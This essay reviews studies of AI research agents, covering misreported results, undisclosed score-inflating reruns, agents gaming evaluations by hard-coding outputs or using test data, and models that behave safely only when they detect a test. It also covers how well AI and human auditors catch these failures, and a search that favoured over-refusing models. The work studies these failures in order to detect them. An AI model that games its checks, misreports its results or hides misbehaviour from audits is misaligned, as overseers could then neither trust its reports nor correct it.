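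Suppose an agent explains that A, one component of its winning recipe, works by keeping training stable at high learning rates. A should then help less at a low learning rate. Running the recipe with and without A at the lower rate, on enough seeds to see the difference, would test this. If A helps just as much there, the explanation is probably wrong. If A helps less, the result supports the explanation, though other explanations might predict the same thing.

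### Deception, confusion or poor records

Agents may give bad explanations because they are trying to mislead, are confused, or are losing track of their own results. The evidence suggests that all three happen, probably in different cases.

Eulig's agents look confused rather than deceptive, because they printed tables that refuted their arguments, which an agent trying to deceive its readers would have good reason to leave out. One of the Gemini agents even pointed out that its measure had reversed at 25 metres, blamed light scattering, and still called the measure robust.

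Alfaqeeh and colleagues think most of the unsupported numbers in their sample come from poor record-keeping. They point out that human researchers make many similar mistakes, and that an automated check of psychology papers found at least one statistical inconsistency in about half of them. They suggest that software insert numbers into papers directly from the result files instead of letting agents retype them.

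Alfaqeeh and colleagues argue that an unsupported number was probably not invented if it appears somewhere in the agent's files. They found a match for 47 of the 53 unsupported results, or 89%. Their conclusion is plausible, but this figure supports it less strongly than it seems to, because the files contain so many numbers that most invented ones would match too. When they searched for deliberately wrong numbers as decoys, 88% matched some entry, and 72% still did when they ignored bulk data. The 89% match rate is therefore about what we would expect if the agents had made up every unsupported result.

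The individual cases are better evidence. One agent reported 0.9992 for its own method, which was exactly the baseline's value on the same measure. It is much more likely that the agent mixed up the two results than that it invented a number that happened to match. The 1.57 matched only a time in seconds, so that match may be a coincidence. Alfaqeeh and colleagues say that only a few of the 47 matched an unrelated line like this, so mix-ups probably account for most of the 47.

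It would help to know whether the errors tend to make the agent's work look better. If an agent is merely careless, it should sometimes report its own method as worse than it was. The judge's two examples, claiming 400 passes instead of 320 and ten seeds instead of nine, both exaggerate the work, but two are too few to establish a pattern. Even a clear pattern would not prove that the agent intended to deceive, because an agent that rechecks disappointing numbers and accepts pleasing ones, as people also do, will end up with errors in its favor.

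Search length also explains little of the inaccurate reporting. The papers that failed the integrity check came from runs with a median length of 9.2 hours, compared with 2.3 hours for those that passed. But when Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared runs by the same agent, the longer ones were not noticeably worse. Some agents take longer and also report their work less accurately.

The case for deception is strongest in InnovationEval. The agents recognized that the reruns would inflate their scores, did them anyway, and then said little or nothing about them. Most researchers would call this misconduct if a colleague did it. Owen and Bye are more cautious, saying it is unclear whether the agents were cheating intentionally, confused or behaving incoherently. An agent may also write its report long after the reruns, from notes that no longer mention why it did them. Researchers could test whether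 forgetting explains the omission by reminding the agent of its reason for the reruns just before it writes. If it still leaves them out, forgetting is no longer a good explanation.

The cause of an error matters because it affects where other errors are likely to be. A careless agent makes mistakes throughout its report, so checking a random sample of its numbers gives a fair idea of the rest. An agent that wants to look good will be most careful with whatever it expects people to check, and a reviewer who finds the headline numbers correct may then trust the parts nobody has checked.

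## Whether reviewers notice a recipe that won for the wrong reason

An AI auditor that reads only an agent's write-up may do little better than chance at judging whether the result is sound. Auditors do much better when they also see the logs and code, though they still miss bad results and raise false alarms. Most of the evidence concerns agents' research papers, not training recipes, but the reviewer's position is similar because in both cases an agent has made many attempts, picked one and explained why it is good.

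### An AI auditor with and without the logs

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examines two systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, that carry out research and write papers on their own. Both try several versions of an experiment, and an AI model chooses which one to build on or report. This step is much like picking the winner of a recipe search.

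An automated research system should choose among candidates by their training and validation scores, not their test scores. To check whether two systems did this, Luo and colleagues took five candidates from each of 20 projects, ranked so that the same candidate was best on the training, validation and test data. Then they reversed the test scores and left the training and validation scores unchanged. After the reversal, the AI Scientist v2 picked the candidate with the best validation score 31.5% of the time, down from 82.0%, and the candidate with the worst validation score 49.0% of the time, up from zero. Agent Laboratory shifted in the same direction, but less. Both systems were choosing partly by test score, so the test scores in the papers they write are subject to the winner's curse.

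Luo and colleagues then tested whether an AI auditor could detect this after-the-fact selection and three other flaws. For each flaw they assembled 200 projects, half with the flaw and half without. Data leakage and misleading metrics were rare in the systems' own work, so Luo and colleagues planted those flaws by hand. The auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, received a description of the flaw and judged the projects under two conditions, with the paper alone and with the paper, logs and code. In the table, the true positive rate is the share of flawed projects the auditor flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of sound projects it flagged.

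| Flaw | Accuracy, paper alone | True / false positive rate | Accuracy with logs and code | True / false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing favourable benchmarks | 57.5% | 67% / 52% | 72.5% | 87% / 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 47% / 56% | 80.0% | 83% / 22% |
| Misleading metrics | 49.0% | 42% / 44% | 73.5% | 76% / 29% |
| After-the-fact selection | 53.5% | 32% / 25% | 70.0% | 67% / 27% |
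| All four | 51.4% | 47% / 44% | 74.0% | 78% / 30% |

With only the paper, the auditor did about as well as guessing, which would be right half the time. It flagged data leakage more often in sound projects than in projects that had it. With the logs and code, it caught about twice as many cases of after-the-fact selection but still missed a third of them, and it wrongly flagged sound projects about as often as before.

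Gemini 2.5 Flash is an old model, and a current one would probably do better with the same files. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports accuracies of 53.7% with the paper alone and 81.5% with the other files, apparently from a revised version of the study. The first figure is still close to chance, as we would expect if the paper doesn't contain the evidence.

In another experiment, Luo and colleagues randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels without telling the systems, so a model scored on those labels could be expected to reach no more than about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported between 97% and 100% in four of 20 runs. It had sometimes replaced the data with a subset or with examples of its own, and its papers did not always mention this. When they didn't, a reader who was unaware of the flipped labels would see only an excellent result, but could discover the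 change to the test data by reading the code.

### When bad winners are rare

Half of the projects in the auditor's test were flawed. If bad winners are much rarer than that in practice, most of the auditor's flags will be wrong. Suppose the auditor has the logs and code for 1,000 winners, of which 50 owe their place to after-the-fact selection and 950 are sound.

bad winners flagged = 0.67 × 50 = 33.5

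sound winners flagged = 0.27 × 950 = 256.5

share of flags that are false = 256.5 / (33.5 + 256.5) = 88%

More generally, if p is the share of winners that are bad, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate, then

share of flags that are false = F(1 − p) / (F(1 − p) + Tp).

| Share of winners that are bad | False flags, paper alone | False flags with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 94% | 88% |
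| 1 in 5 | 76% | 62% |
| 1 in 2 | 44% | 29% |

The auditor is still useful for deciding which winners to investigate. Investigating the 290 flagged winners could uncover about 33 of the 50 bad ones, whereas investigating 290 at random would uncover only 14 or 15. But a flag raises the chance that a winner is bad only from 5% to 12%, while a clean verdict lowers it to about 2%. A flag is therefore a good reason to rerun a recipe, but too weak to justify disqualifying it.

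Adding a second auditor has limited benefit. If two such auditors made unrelated mistakes and a winner counted as suspicious only when both flagged it, 76% of the flags would still be false, and the pair would miss more than half of the bad winners. Two auditors reading the same log would probably make some of the same mistakes. For half of the flags to be correct, a single auditor would have to lower its false positive rate from 27% to about 3.5% while still catching as many bad winners.

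### Auditors that knew what to look for

Stronger auditors have done much better on blatant cheating. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents published scientific models to improve, for tasks such as forecasting forest carbon and classifying stars. In a pilot study with the original code and data, agents gamed the evaluation on 5 of 12 tasks. They reported results only for a favourable part of the test set, used test data to guide their choices, altered the metric or wrote the final outputs directly into the code.

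For the main study, Zhong and colleagues hid the test data from the agents that improved the models. A separate agent scored the results, and an auditing agent read the full session logs and compared suspicious passages with the code. To check the auditing, they used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model flagged all five known cases of gaming from the pilot and none of 40 runs from the main study. People read the 15 reports on the known cases and 15 reports on runs judged clean, and agreed with the verdicts.

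These results are excellent, but the sample is small. Catching five out of five is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a detection rate as low as 55%. If the 40 runs were all clean, flagging none of them is compatible with a false positive rate as high as 7%. If one winner in 20 were bad, 71% of the flags from an auditor with those two rates would be false. The real rates are probably better, but five cases are too few to show this.

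The auditors had a description of each kind of cheat before they saw an example of it. Their instructions listed patterns to detect, such as reading test data, changing the evaluation script and hard-coding outputs. Zhong and colleagues based this list on the gaming in the pilot study, which also supplied the five test cases. A larger sample of the same kind would therefore not settle whether the auditors can catch a cheat that nobody has thought of.

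Auditors can find a shortcut much more easily if it has been described to them. An auditor who knows that agents alter evaluation scripts can compare the script with the original. To catch an unforeseen shortcut, the auditor has to notice a step that looks like ordinary work and realize that it defeats the purpose of the test. One shortcut that surprised Wen and colleagues was choosing the most common answer to each mathematics problem, which doesn't involve test data, an altered script or an invented result.

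The instructions also asked auditors to look for any other form of misconduct, so they might catch some unforeseen cheats. Researchers could measure this by leaving each kind of cheat out of the instructions in turn and checking whether auditors still flag it, though these would still be cheats the researchers had thought of.

An auditor looking for misconduct may also be right to find none in a run whose recipe won for the wrong reason. An agent that honestly tunes a recipe to one year's flights, or gets a lucky seed, has done nothing wrong. Careless or half-hearted work can also look nothing like cheating.

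### How the record affects the audit

Logs help only if the auditor can find the relevant part of them. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) describe a research system that stores its work as a tree of checkpoints. Each checkpoint contains the question the agent was investigating, a report of what it found and, where relevant, a snapshot of the code. The researchers compared these records with those of two other systems, an automated scientist called Kosmos and an ordinary coding agent running in a loop. All three had built programs that classify stars by how their brightness varies.

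The test went as follows.

1. The researchers took 50 claims from each system's final report.
2. They altered 25 of the claims to make the results look better than they were.
3. An AI auditor with access to the system's records tried to identify the altered claims and cite evidence against them.
4. They repeated this with five different selections of claims, using three auditor models of different strengths.

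They scored the auditors by F1, which combines missed errors and false alarms in one number:

F1 = 2 × correct flags / (2 × correct flags + false flags + missed errors).

The strongest auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached an F1 of 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's records, and the two weaker models came close. Auditors did worse with the records of Kosmos and the coding agent, and the choice of auditor mattered more there. When GPT-5.6 Sol had only the reports, its F1 fell to 0.268 for DiscoveryAgent, 0.135 for Kosmos and 0.315 for the coding agent, which means it missed most of the altered claims.

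The records contained evidence of the errors that auditors missed, but it was hard to find. One altered claim raised the share of stars with data in a particular colour band from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six auditors caught it, because the summary in Kosmos's records pointed to another file that held the true figure. In the coding agent's report, the researchers deleted a warning that the same validation set had been used both to choose and to evaluate the model. All three auditors given this alteration missed it. That warning may be the most important sentence in the report for anyone asking whether a winner's score is inflated, but the evidence for it was scattered across several experiments.

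Queen and colleagues built DiscoveryAgent themselves, and the three systems' reports made different claims. However, the advantage remained after they accounted for the difficulty and type of the errors. An orderly record seems to make auditing easier, but the size of the effect might differ for another system.

The high score also measures a fairly narrow skill. Each altered claim contradicted something in the record, so the auditor could succeed by comparing the two. If an agent exploits a leaky benchmark and reports its score accurately, the record won't contradict the claim. Even a very good auditor would also raise many false flags when errors are rare. An auditor that misjudged 3.5% of both altered and genuine claims would score 0.965 in this test, but if only one claim in 20 were wrong, 41% of its flags would be false.

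### What people catch

Conferences don't usually expect human reviewers to examine all of a paper's code, and a comparison of papers written by AI agents suggests how much this matters. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents write 39 computer science papers each. One AI reviewer scored each paper from the manuscript alone. A panel of AI reviewers then scored the papers with access to the code, logs and results. Two of the researchers then examined each paper together with its files and the AI reviews. The scores in the table use the 0-to-10 scale of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

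| Agent | Score, manuscript alone | Score with code and results | Papers that did not match their code or results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% |

Claude Code scored half a point higher than Codex on the manuscripts alone, about level with the average human submission to ICLR. With the code and results, its lead almost disappeared, and the researchers found far more mismatches in its papers. They judged none of the 117 papers good enough for a top conference.

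The two sets of scores came from different reviewers with different instructions, so some of the drop may not be due to the extra files. The human inspection is more direct evidence, because checking a number against the results file doesn't depend on judgment. But the researchers had already seen the AI reviews, and nobody planted errors, so we don't know how many problems they overlooked.

People can also disagree about the same files. In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited volunteers to review 140 papers from their automated research system. The 55 reviewers could see the code, logs and raw outputs, and had to check the papers for eight kinds of integrity problem, including invented results and flawed experiments. They flagged problems in 39 papers, across 47 of their 282 reviews.

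If the reviewers had been good at detecting the same problems, their flags should have clustered on the same papers. They hardly did. Of the 140 papers, 45 had one review, 48 had two and 47 had three. If each review had independently had a one-in-six chance of raising a flag, whatever the paper, we would expect flags on

45 × (1/6) + 48 × (1 − (5/6)²) + 47 × (1 − (5/6)³) = 42 papers,

which is close to the actual 39. So a flag from one reviewer was little guide to whether another would flag the same paper. Some reviewers probably missed real problems, and others may have objected to things that their colleagues considered acceptable.

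Tang and colleagues also found that reviewers flagged an integrity problem in 43.5% of the reviews that gave the lowest rating, but in only 2.0% of those that gave a 6, the highest rating anyone awarded. They conclude that integrity problems are concentrated in the weakest papers, but reviewers may also look harder for problems in work they already dislike, or lower their rating because they found one. If people check less carefully when a result looks good, they are likely to check a winning recipe least carefully.

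Reviewers who know the subject unusually well can recognize bad work with more confidence. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a "shadow evaluation", in which the researchers behind two unpublished papers let an agent work on the same research questions. The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, as well as processors for experiments. It could not see the researchers' findings. The researchers then graded its papers as they would a conference submission.

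The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who graded a paper on language model personas, wrote that its results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices". Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto objected that the other agent had tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no such signal could work.

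Africa's suspicion is one that a reviewer of a winning recipe might have, but the logs do not clearly support it. Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' raw exchanges and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make a conclusion more convincing. The agents had begun with more marketable claims and dropped them when the experiments went badly. Africa could still be right, because an agent can make choices after seeing its results without hiding anything. So an expert can have good reason to think something is wrong without identifying what went wrong.

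The agents' own AI reviewer raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but it listed them among numerous minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A reviewer can therefore notice a fatal problem without making clear that it is fatal. The main comparison included only two papers, the graders knew that an agent had written them, and both papers reported mainly negative results. The experts' rejections are therefore not evidence that they would have noticed when a recipe got a high score for the wrong reason.

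Queen and colleagues came closer to testing this. They generated a paper about one of DiscoveryAgent's searches, for a model that predicts how mutations affect proteins, and inserted errors that misrepresented the code or logs. Eight people each had an hour to find the errors. Four had the paper and the code, and the other four also had the checkpoints and an AI audit agent they could ask about the checkpoints.

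| What the reviewers had | Findings reported | Findings that matched an inserted error | Different inserted errors found per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper and code | 21 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Paper, code, checkpoints and audit agent | 33 | 14 | 3.50 |

With only the paper and code, the four reviewers found just one inserted error between them in four hours of work. This is striking even for such a small group, because many people would consider sharing the code full transparency. Findings that matched no inserted error may still have been correct, since a paper generated from an agent's work could easily contain other errors. The better-equipped group had both richer records and an AI assistant, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the records from that of the assistant.

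None of these studies hid a recipe that had won for the wrong reason among the runs of a training search and asked people to find it. Queen and colleagues planted errors in the account of a search, not in the search itself. We therefore can't tell from these results how often people would notice a bad winner. Researchers could measure this by adding a leaky dataset or a faulty scorer to some searches and not others, then giving reviewers the winners without saying which were which. The people who ran the searches should not be the only reviewers, because Arcadia Impact's researchers sometimes badly misjudged their own.

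Reviewers sometimes catch real cases. During the same protein project, an audit agent looked into why DiscoveryAgent was using a set of stored predictions. It traced them to a download of held-out test data, which the system had been told to avoid, and identified the round in which this happened. Queen and colleagues went back to the checkpoint from before that round, blocked the relevant web addresses and reran the rest of the search. Because they had the checkpoints, they could both explain the suspicious result and see how the search would go without the leak.

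### Facts that are missing from the output

Even a skilled reviewer cannot check some facts about a winning recipe from its code, scores and write-up, including how many attempts it took to find. Suppose two agents submit the same recipe with the same score of 50.9, against a baseline of 50.0 and with a standard deviation of 0.3 between seeds. One agent ran a single recipe once, while the other ran 1,000 recipes and submitted the best. If no recipe is better than the baseline, the first agent had about one chance in 740 of scoring that high, and the second had about three chances in four. The score is therefore good evidence of an improvement if it came from the first agent and almost no evidence if it came from the second, but a reviewer cannot tell which because the submissions are identical.

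Waks and Glocker (2026), in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, make a general argument of this kind. Suppose an agent's files lack a particular result, such as a test on a second dataset. The agent's claim is acceptable if the research plan made that result optional, but not if the plan required it before the claim could be made. A reviewer who sees only the files must treat both cases alike, however skilled the reviewer is, because the files don't show which plan applied.

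The researchers tested this on eight pairs of study packages they had written, each with a sound version and a faulty one. Eighteen AI models judged each package separately without seeing the approved plan. When the fault was a visible contradiction, such as two methods receiving different amounts of training, 16 to 18 of the models flagged it. They almost never flagged missing information. Two of the 18 flagged a package with no declaration of how its data had been split, and one flagged a package without a required results file.

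This pattern fits the argument but is weak evidence for it. The instructions told the models to abstain if they had too little information, so abstaining was often the right answer. No model called a faulty package sound. A simple program given the approved plan caught all eight faults with no false alarms, but it also had a rule written for each fault. Waks and Glocker acknowledge that they cannot tell from this comparison how much of its success came from the plan and how much from the rules.

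Their remedy is a study contract, which a person approves before the work begins and the agent cannot change afterwards. It records

C = (Q, D, A, M, R, O, H, Π),

where Q is the question and how far the claim may extend, D the data, A the methods under comparison, M the metrics and decision rules, R the list of expected runs, O the evidence that each claim requires, H the record of who approved what, and Π the rules for changing course. Software then compares the contract with what the agent ran. If the contract lists 24 runs and only 20 succeed, the final account has to include all 24. A retry counts as another attempt at the same run, so an agent cannot make failures disappear by repeating them until they work.

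A recipe search is harder to fit into a contract, because the agent chooses each run after seeing the results of earlier ones. The purpose of Π is to let a person approve the search space, the stopping rule and the conditions for adding runs, and leave the individual choices to the agent. To go outside those limits, the agent must ask for an amendment or label the result as exploratory. In the example of the two identical submissions, a reviewer could tell from the contract and the record of attempts which agent had run 1,000 recipes.

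Most of this is still a proposal. The existing software can enforce limits on attempts and retries in simple cases, but it cannot handle early stopping or runs that finish at different times, both of which are common in large searches. The scheme also depends on a record of the runs that the agent cannot alter. An agent that gets credit for fulfilling contracts may game them by proposing studies so narrow that the contracts are easy to fulfil. Waks and Glocker suggest testing for this by holding the research task fixed and measuring the usefulness of the results separately.

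A reviewer who reruns the recipe and the baseline on fresh seeds and new data can find out which is better without knowing the number of attempts. A contract is more useful for revealing what reruns cannot, such as comparisons the agent planned and then dropped because they went badly. It offers little protection against a flawed benchmark, because an agent can follow an approved plan exactly and still win through a leak that the person who approved it did not know about.

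## Whether a recipe can be trusted without an explanation

Reviewers can miss a flaw in a test even when they have every file. People who want to use a winning recipe can respond by testing it more widely or by insisting on a reason to expect it to work.

1. A search keeps whatever raises the score.
2. No finite set of tests can distinguish every good recipe from every recipe that exploits the tests.
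3. A reason that people can check helps them predict where a recipe will fail outside the tests.
4. A search that produces recipes without reasons therefore takes away a safeguard.

### How well the argument holds up

A recipe can have a good reason behind it before anyone measures its score, because agents do not try changes at random. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents surveyed the literature before searching for ways to make language models safer. When the aim was to reduce sycophancy, 98% of the methods the agents proposed trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which builds on a technique that people published in 2023.

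But the search still chooses among such proposals by score, and some raise the score in a way nobody wants. In one run, 12 agents spent a week trying to make a model with 32 billion weights safer on ten kinds of harm at once. A perfect model would get a combined score of 100, and the winner got 21.61. Another submission scored 48.02, but its model refused more harmless requests, and Chen and colleagues had set a rule in advance to reject such models. Every submission that scored between the two broke the same rule. Without it, the search would have picked an over-cautious model, because a search keeps whatever raises the score unless someone has thought of a rule against it.

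No finite set of tests catches every problem, but a defender of testing can reply that this is equally true of drugs, bridges and recipes designed by people. Trust in a recipe then depends on how likely an exploit is to survive the tests. If each of ten tests catches a random half of all exploits, independently of the others, only about one exploit in 1,000 survives all ten. But if 5% of exploits work on every test because the tests share a flaw, at least 5% survive, and adding more tests with the same flaw won't help. This could happen in practice, since the shortcuts in Wen and colleagues' mathematics and programming tasks also passed the out-of-distribution tests.

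The claim that reasons help people predict failures faces a different objection, which is that reasons have a poor record. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven kinds of failure. For three of the seven kinds, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's other abilities intact. The agents also wrote a motivation for every method they tried, but most of the methods did not win.

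Knowing the reason behind a recipe can help people predict where it will stop working, even if it doesn't help them predict which recipe will win. The best human idea and the best agent method for reducing deception relied on much the same reasoning. A small model, Gemma-2-2B, states a fact correctly when asked neutrally but contradicts it under pressure, for example when the user offers a tip for a pleasing answer. Both methods therefore trained the model to give the same answer with and without the pressure. If this reasoning is right, the training should help with facts the model knows and do little for questions it gets wrong even without pressure. A person can test this by sorting questions by how the model answers them without pressure.

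Knowing why the methods work also suggests a side effect to check for. A model that learns only to resist pressure might start contradicting users who are right, so both methods included examples where the user was right. Someone who knew only a method's score for reducing deception would have no particular reason to check for this.

Not knowing why a recipe won may not leave people worse off overall, because they can spend the time they save on other safeguards. An agent in the study cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers were paid $150. *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that agents can do a huge amount of the work of testing and improving evaluation methods. People can also look for an explanation after a recipe has won, as theorists did for Lion.

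This is a good reply when people can test a recipe under the conditions in which they will use it, and when discovering a failure late would do little harm. Each month, for example, an airline can compare its delay predictions with the actual delays. The reply is weaker for a recipe that is supposed to make a powerful model honest, because it may be impossible to safely test the model in the situations that matter most.

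### The evidence for wide testing

The main rival view is that a recipe doesn't need an explanation if it passes enough different tests. The best evidence for this view is the main experiment in the same August 2026 study from Anthropic. For each of ten alignment failures, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for a way to train the failure out of a small model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

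The agents' score combined three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, where 1 is a perfect score,

share of gap closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

The search scored each method by the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 60% of the gap on one benchmark and 15% on another scores √(0.60 × 0.15) = 30%, and a method that fails to improve one of them scores zero however well it does on the other. This makes it hard to win by exploiting a single benchmark.

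Chen and colleagues then used a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and retrained larger models with the winning methods. The figures for the gaps closed are scores from the search itself and come from the first version of their study.

| Failure | Gap closed in the search | What the unseen benchmark changed | Size of the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Choices in text adventures | 2× |
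| Deception | 82% | A different incentive to deceive | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | An agent that uses tools | 2× |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | A new family of jailbreaks | 1.8× |
| Social bias | 60% | Scenes with two people and new occupations | 2× |
| Privacy violation | 57% | A regulation left out of the search | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | 41% | New games from the same benchmark | 4.7× |
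| Hallucination | 40% | Checking summaries | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions | 2× |
| Sycophancy | 26% | Pushback over several turns | 2× |

The top method beat the untrained model on the unseen benchmark for all ten failures, and the methods chosen for further testing also worked on the larger models. Some unseen benchmarks were closer to the originals than others. Those for power seeking and privacy were other parts of a benchmark the agents had already optimized for.

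Petri, an auditing tool, provided a more independent test. One AI model invents scenarios to provoke the bad behaviour and talks to the model being tested for up to five turns. A judge then rates the tested model's worst behaviour. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and conversation length. Chen and colleagues used the unseen benchmark to choose which leading methods to audit, but they did not use the audit results to choose anything, so the winner's curse does not inflate those results.

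The breadth of the search probably explains much of this success. When Chen and colleagues had a team optimize for a single prompt-injection benchmark, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but it closed only 2.0% on a second and widened the gap on a third by 11.9%. Three other teams each optimized for a different jailbreak benchmark, and their methods also improved the score on that benchmark but, on average, barely improved scores on the others. So recipes that exploit a single benchmark are common, and testing on a few more can reveal them.

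Wide testing was less informative about which of the good methods was best. On deception, which the judge scored from 1 to 10 with lower being safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4 and the winner scored 5.7. On prompt injection, the corresponding scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The winner did little or no better than the mid-ranked method in the audit. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these two failures, and they note that the small models may have had little room left to improve.

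The check on the models' other abilities was also coarse and would usually miss a drop of less than 11 to 13 percentage points, so all ten winners passed despite scoring lower on following instructions. If gains and losses were equally likely and the ten results were independent, all ten would be losses about one time in 1,000. Some of the ten share a baseline, so the true odds are less extreme, but at least some of the losses are probably still real.

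The comparison with human researchers is weaker evidence than the tests. The best agent method beat the best human idea for all seven failures that the researchers worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the researchers had at most eight hours per idea and could not run an experiment and revise, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Anthropic reports that agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and humans closed 20%, but it averaged only the winners of several searches for the agents and every proposal by six people for the humans. When Anthropic compared the best agent method with the best human idea, the agents' method was only 20% better.

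Chen and colleagues later narrowed their claims. They dropped "Reliably" from the original title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and added "Well-characterized". The abstract now says the methods "largely" preserve general capability. The new title fits the evidence better, because agents can optimize against a failure only if someone has already worked out how to measure it.

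The study also does not compare its searches with otherwise identical ones that required no written motivation or description. Every method came with a written motivation, and an AI monitor compared the description with the code before training began.

### Two checkpoints with the same safety score

Suppose two checkpoints get the same excellent score on every safety test, but one is safe in general and the other behaves well only when it detects a test. Telling them apart would require evidence other than their scores.

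More tests of the same kind will help only if the second checkpoint sometimes fails to recognise them as tests. Suppose it fails to recognise one test conversation in 100 and misbehaves in half of those. An audit of 548 conversations, the number Chen and colleagues used for their larger models, would then have a 94% chance of catching the misbehaviour at least once. If the checkpoint fails to recognise only one in 10,000, the chance falls to under 3%.

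*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes this kind of model formally. Let z(x) be 1 if something in the input x makes the model switch to its unsafe behaviour, and 0 otherwise. If

P(z(x) = 1) ≤ ε during testing

for some tiny ε, but z(x) is often 1 in real use, and the model's outputs match those of a safe model whenever z(x) is 0, then the tests reveal very little about the risk in use. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further by building an example. Its researchers made a version of Llama-3 that looks for explicit signs of an evaluation and chooses its behaviour accordingly, and standard audits could not distinguish it from an aligned model. They built it on purpose, so it shows that such a model can exist but not that a recipe search is likely to produce one.

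| Evidence | What the generally safe checkpoint does | What the other checkpoint does | How the evidence could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| More tests of the same kind | Behaves well | Behaves well | It recognises nearly every test |
| The same requests without signs of a test | Behaves well | Behaves worse | Researchers overlook a sign that it uses |
| The same requests while researchers block its internal signal that this is a test | Behaves well | Behaves worse | Researchers block the wrong signal, or damage something else |
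| Records of real use | Behaves well | Behaves worse | Harm may come before anyone notices |

Removing the signs of a test is the most practical of these, and a supporter of wide testing can fairly count it as a wider test. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) explains why it is difficult. The model can use any information in the conversation about whether it is in a test, and researchers can't be sure they have removed all of it. Blocking an internal signal requires access to the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that outsiders often lack this access. The tools that Karvonen and colleagues tried also rarely revealed what had caused a model's behaviour.

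Chen and colleagues took a simpler precaution in their larger searches. A judge rated each conversation from 1 (no sign that the model knew it was being tested) to 10 (the model said so unprompted and explained how it knew). They rejected any method that significantly raised the average rating. This check would miss a model that recognises the test but says nothing about it.

The precaution matters most for capable models. In an early trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, its best data had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But the same kind of audit had guided the search, so the final audit was not an independent test, unlike the audits of the small models. A checkpoint that had become better at recognising audits without saying so could have reached the same 65%.

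Even an explanation of the recipe wouldn't establish that a model trained with it is safe, because the same recipe might produce a generally safe model with one seed and a model that behaves well only when it sees signs of a test with another. But researchers could learn from the explanation which sign to remove. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating, and in ten of these the agent built training data that copied the format of a benchmark. None of the ten reached the top three on its leaderboard, but such a recipe could teach a model to behave well whenever it sees that format. Researchers who understood this would put the same requests in a different format, whereas those who knew only the score might run another thousand tests in the old one.

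Researchers have to test the checkpoint to find out whether it is safe, but to know which tests to run, they need some idea of how it could be unsafe.

### Rewarding explanations that people can check

Wen and colleagues suggest that if searches start to produce ideas that people can't verify, "legibility training" could be part of the remedy. In the best-known precedent, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a large model, the prover, to solve grade-school mathematics problems in a way that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check.

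1. The verifier learns to predict which solutions are correct.
2. The prover trains in two roles. In the helpful role, it gets a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it gets a reward for incorrect solutions that do.
3. A new verifier trains on a mixture that includes the latest solutions of both kinds, and the process repeats.

When the researchers rewarded the prover only for correct answers, its accuracy rose, but its solutions became hard to follow, and people with 45 seconds per solution got worse at judging them. After several rounds of the game, people could check the helpful solutions about as easily as the original model's. The prover was then much more accurate than the original model, but less accurate than the prover trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports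 this difference as 60% accuracy instead of 80%. A recipe search that rewarded legibility might similarly have to give up some of its best recipes.

Finding out which explanations are right would take even more computing. Kirchner and colleagues could check a solution with almost no computing because they had an answer key, but there is none for why a recipe won. In the running example, it took 32 runs to establish that most of the gain needs both A and B. At that rate, labelling 1,000 explanations would take 32,000 runs, 32 times as many as the search itself. Without such labels, the training would reward an agent for convincing explanations, whether or not they were right. Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky prover learned to make subtler mistakes, and people became worse at spotting them in a pilot study that the researchers warned had design flaws.

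The method also depends on choosing a verifier of the right size. It worked when the verifier had roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and when it was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to check.

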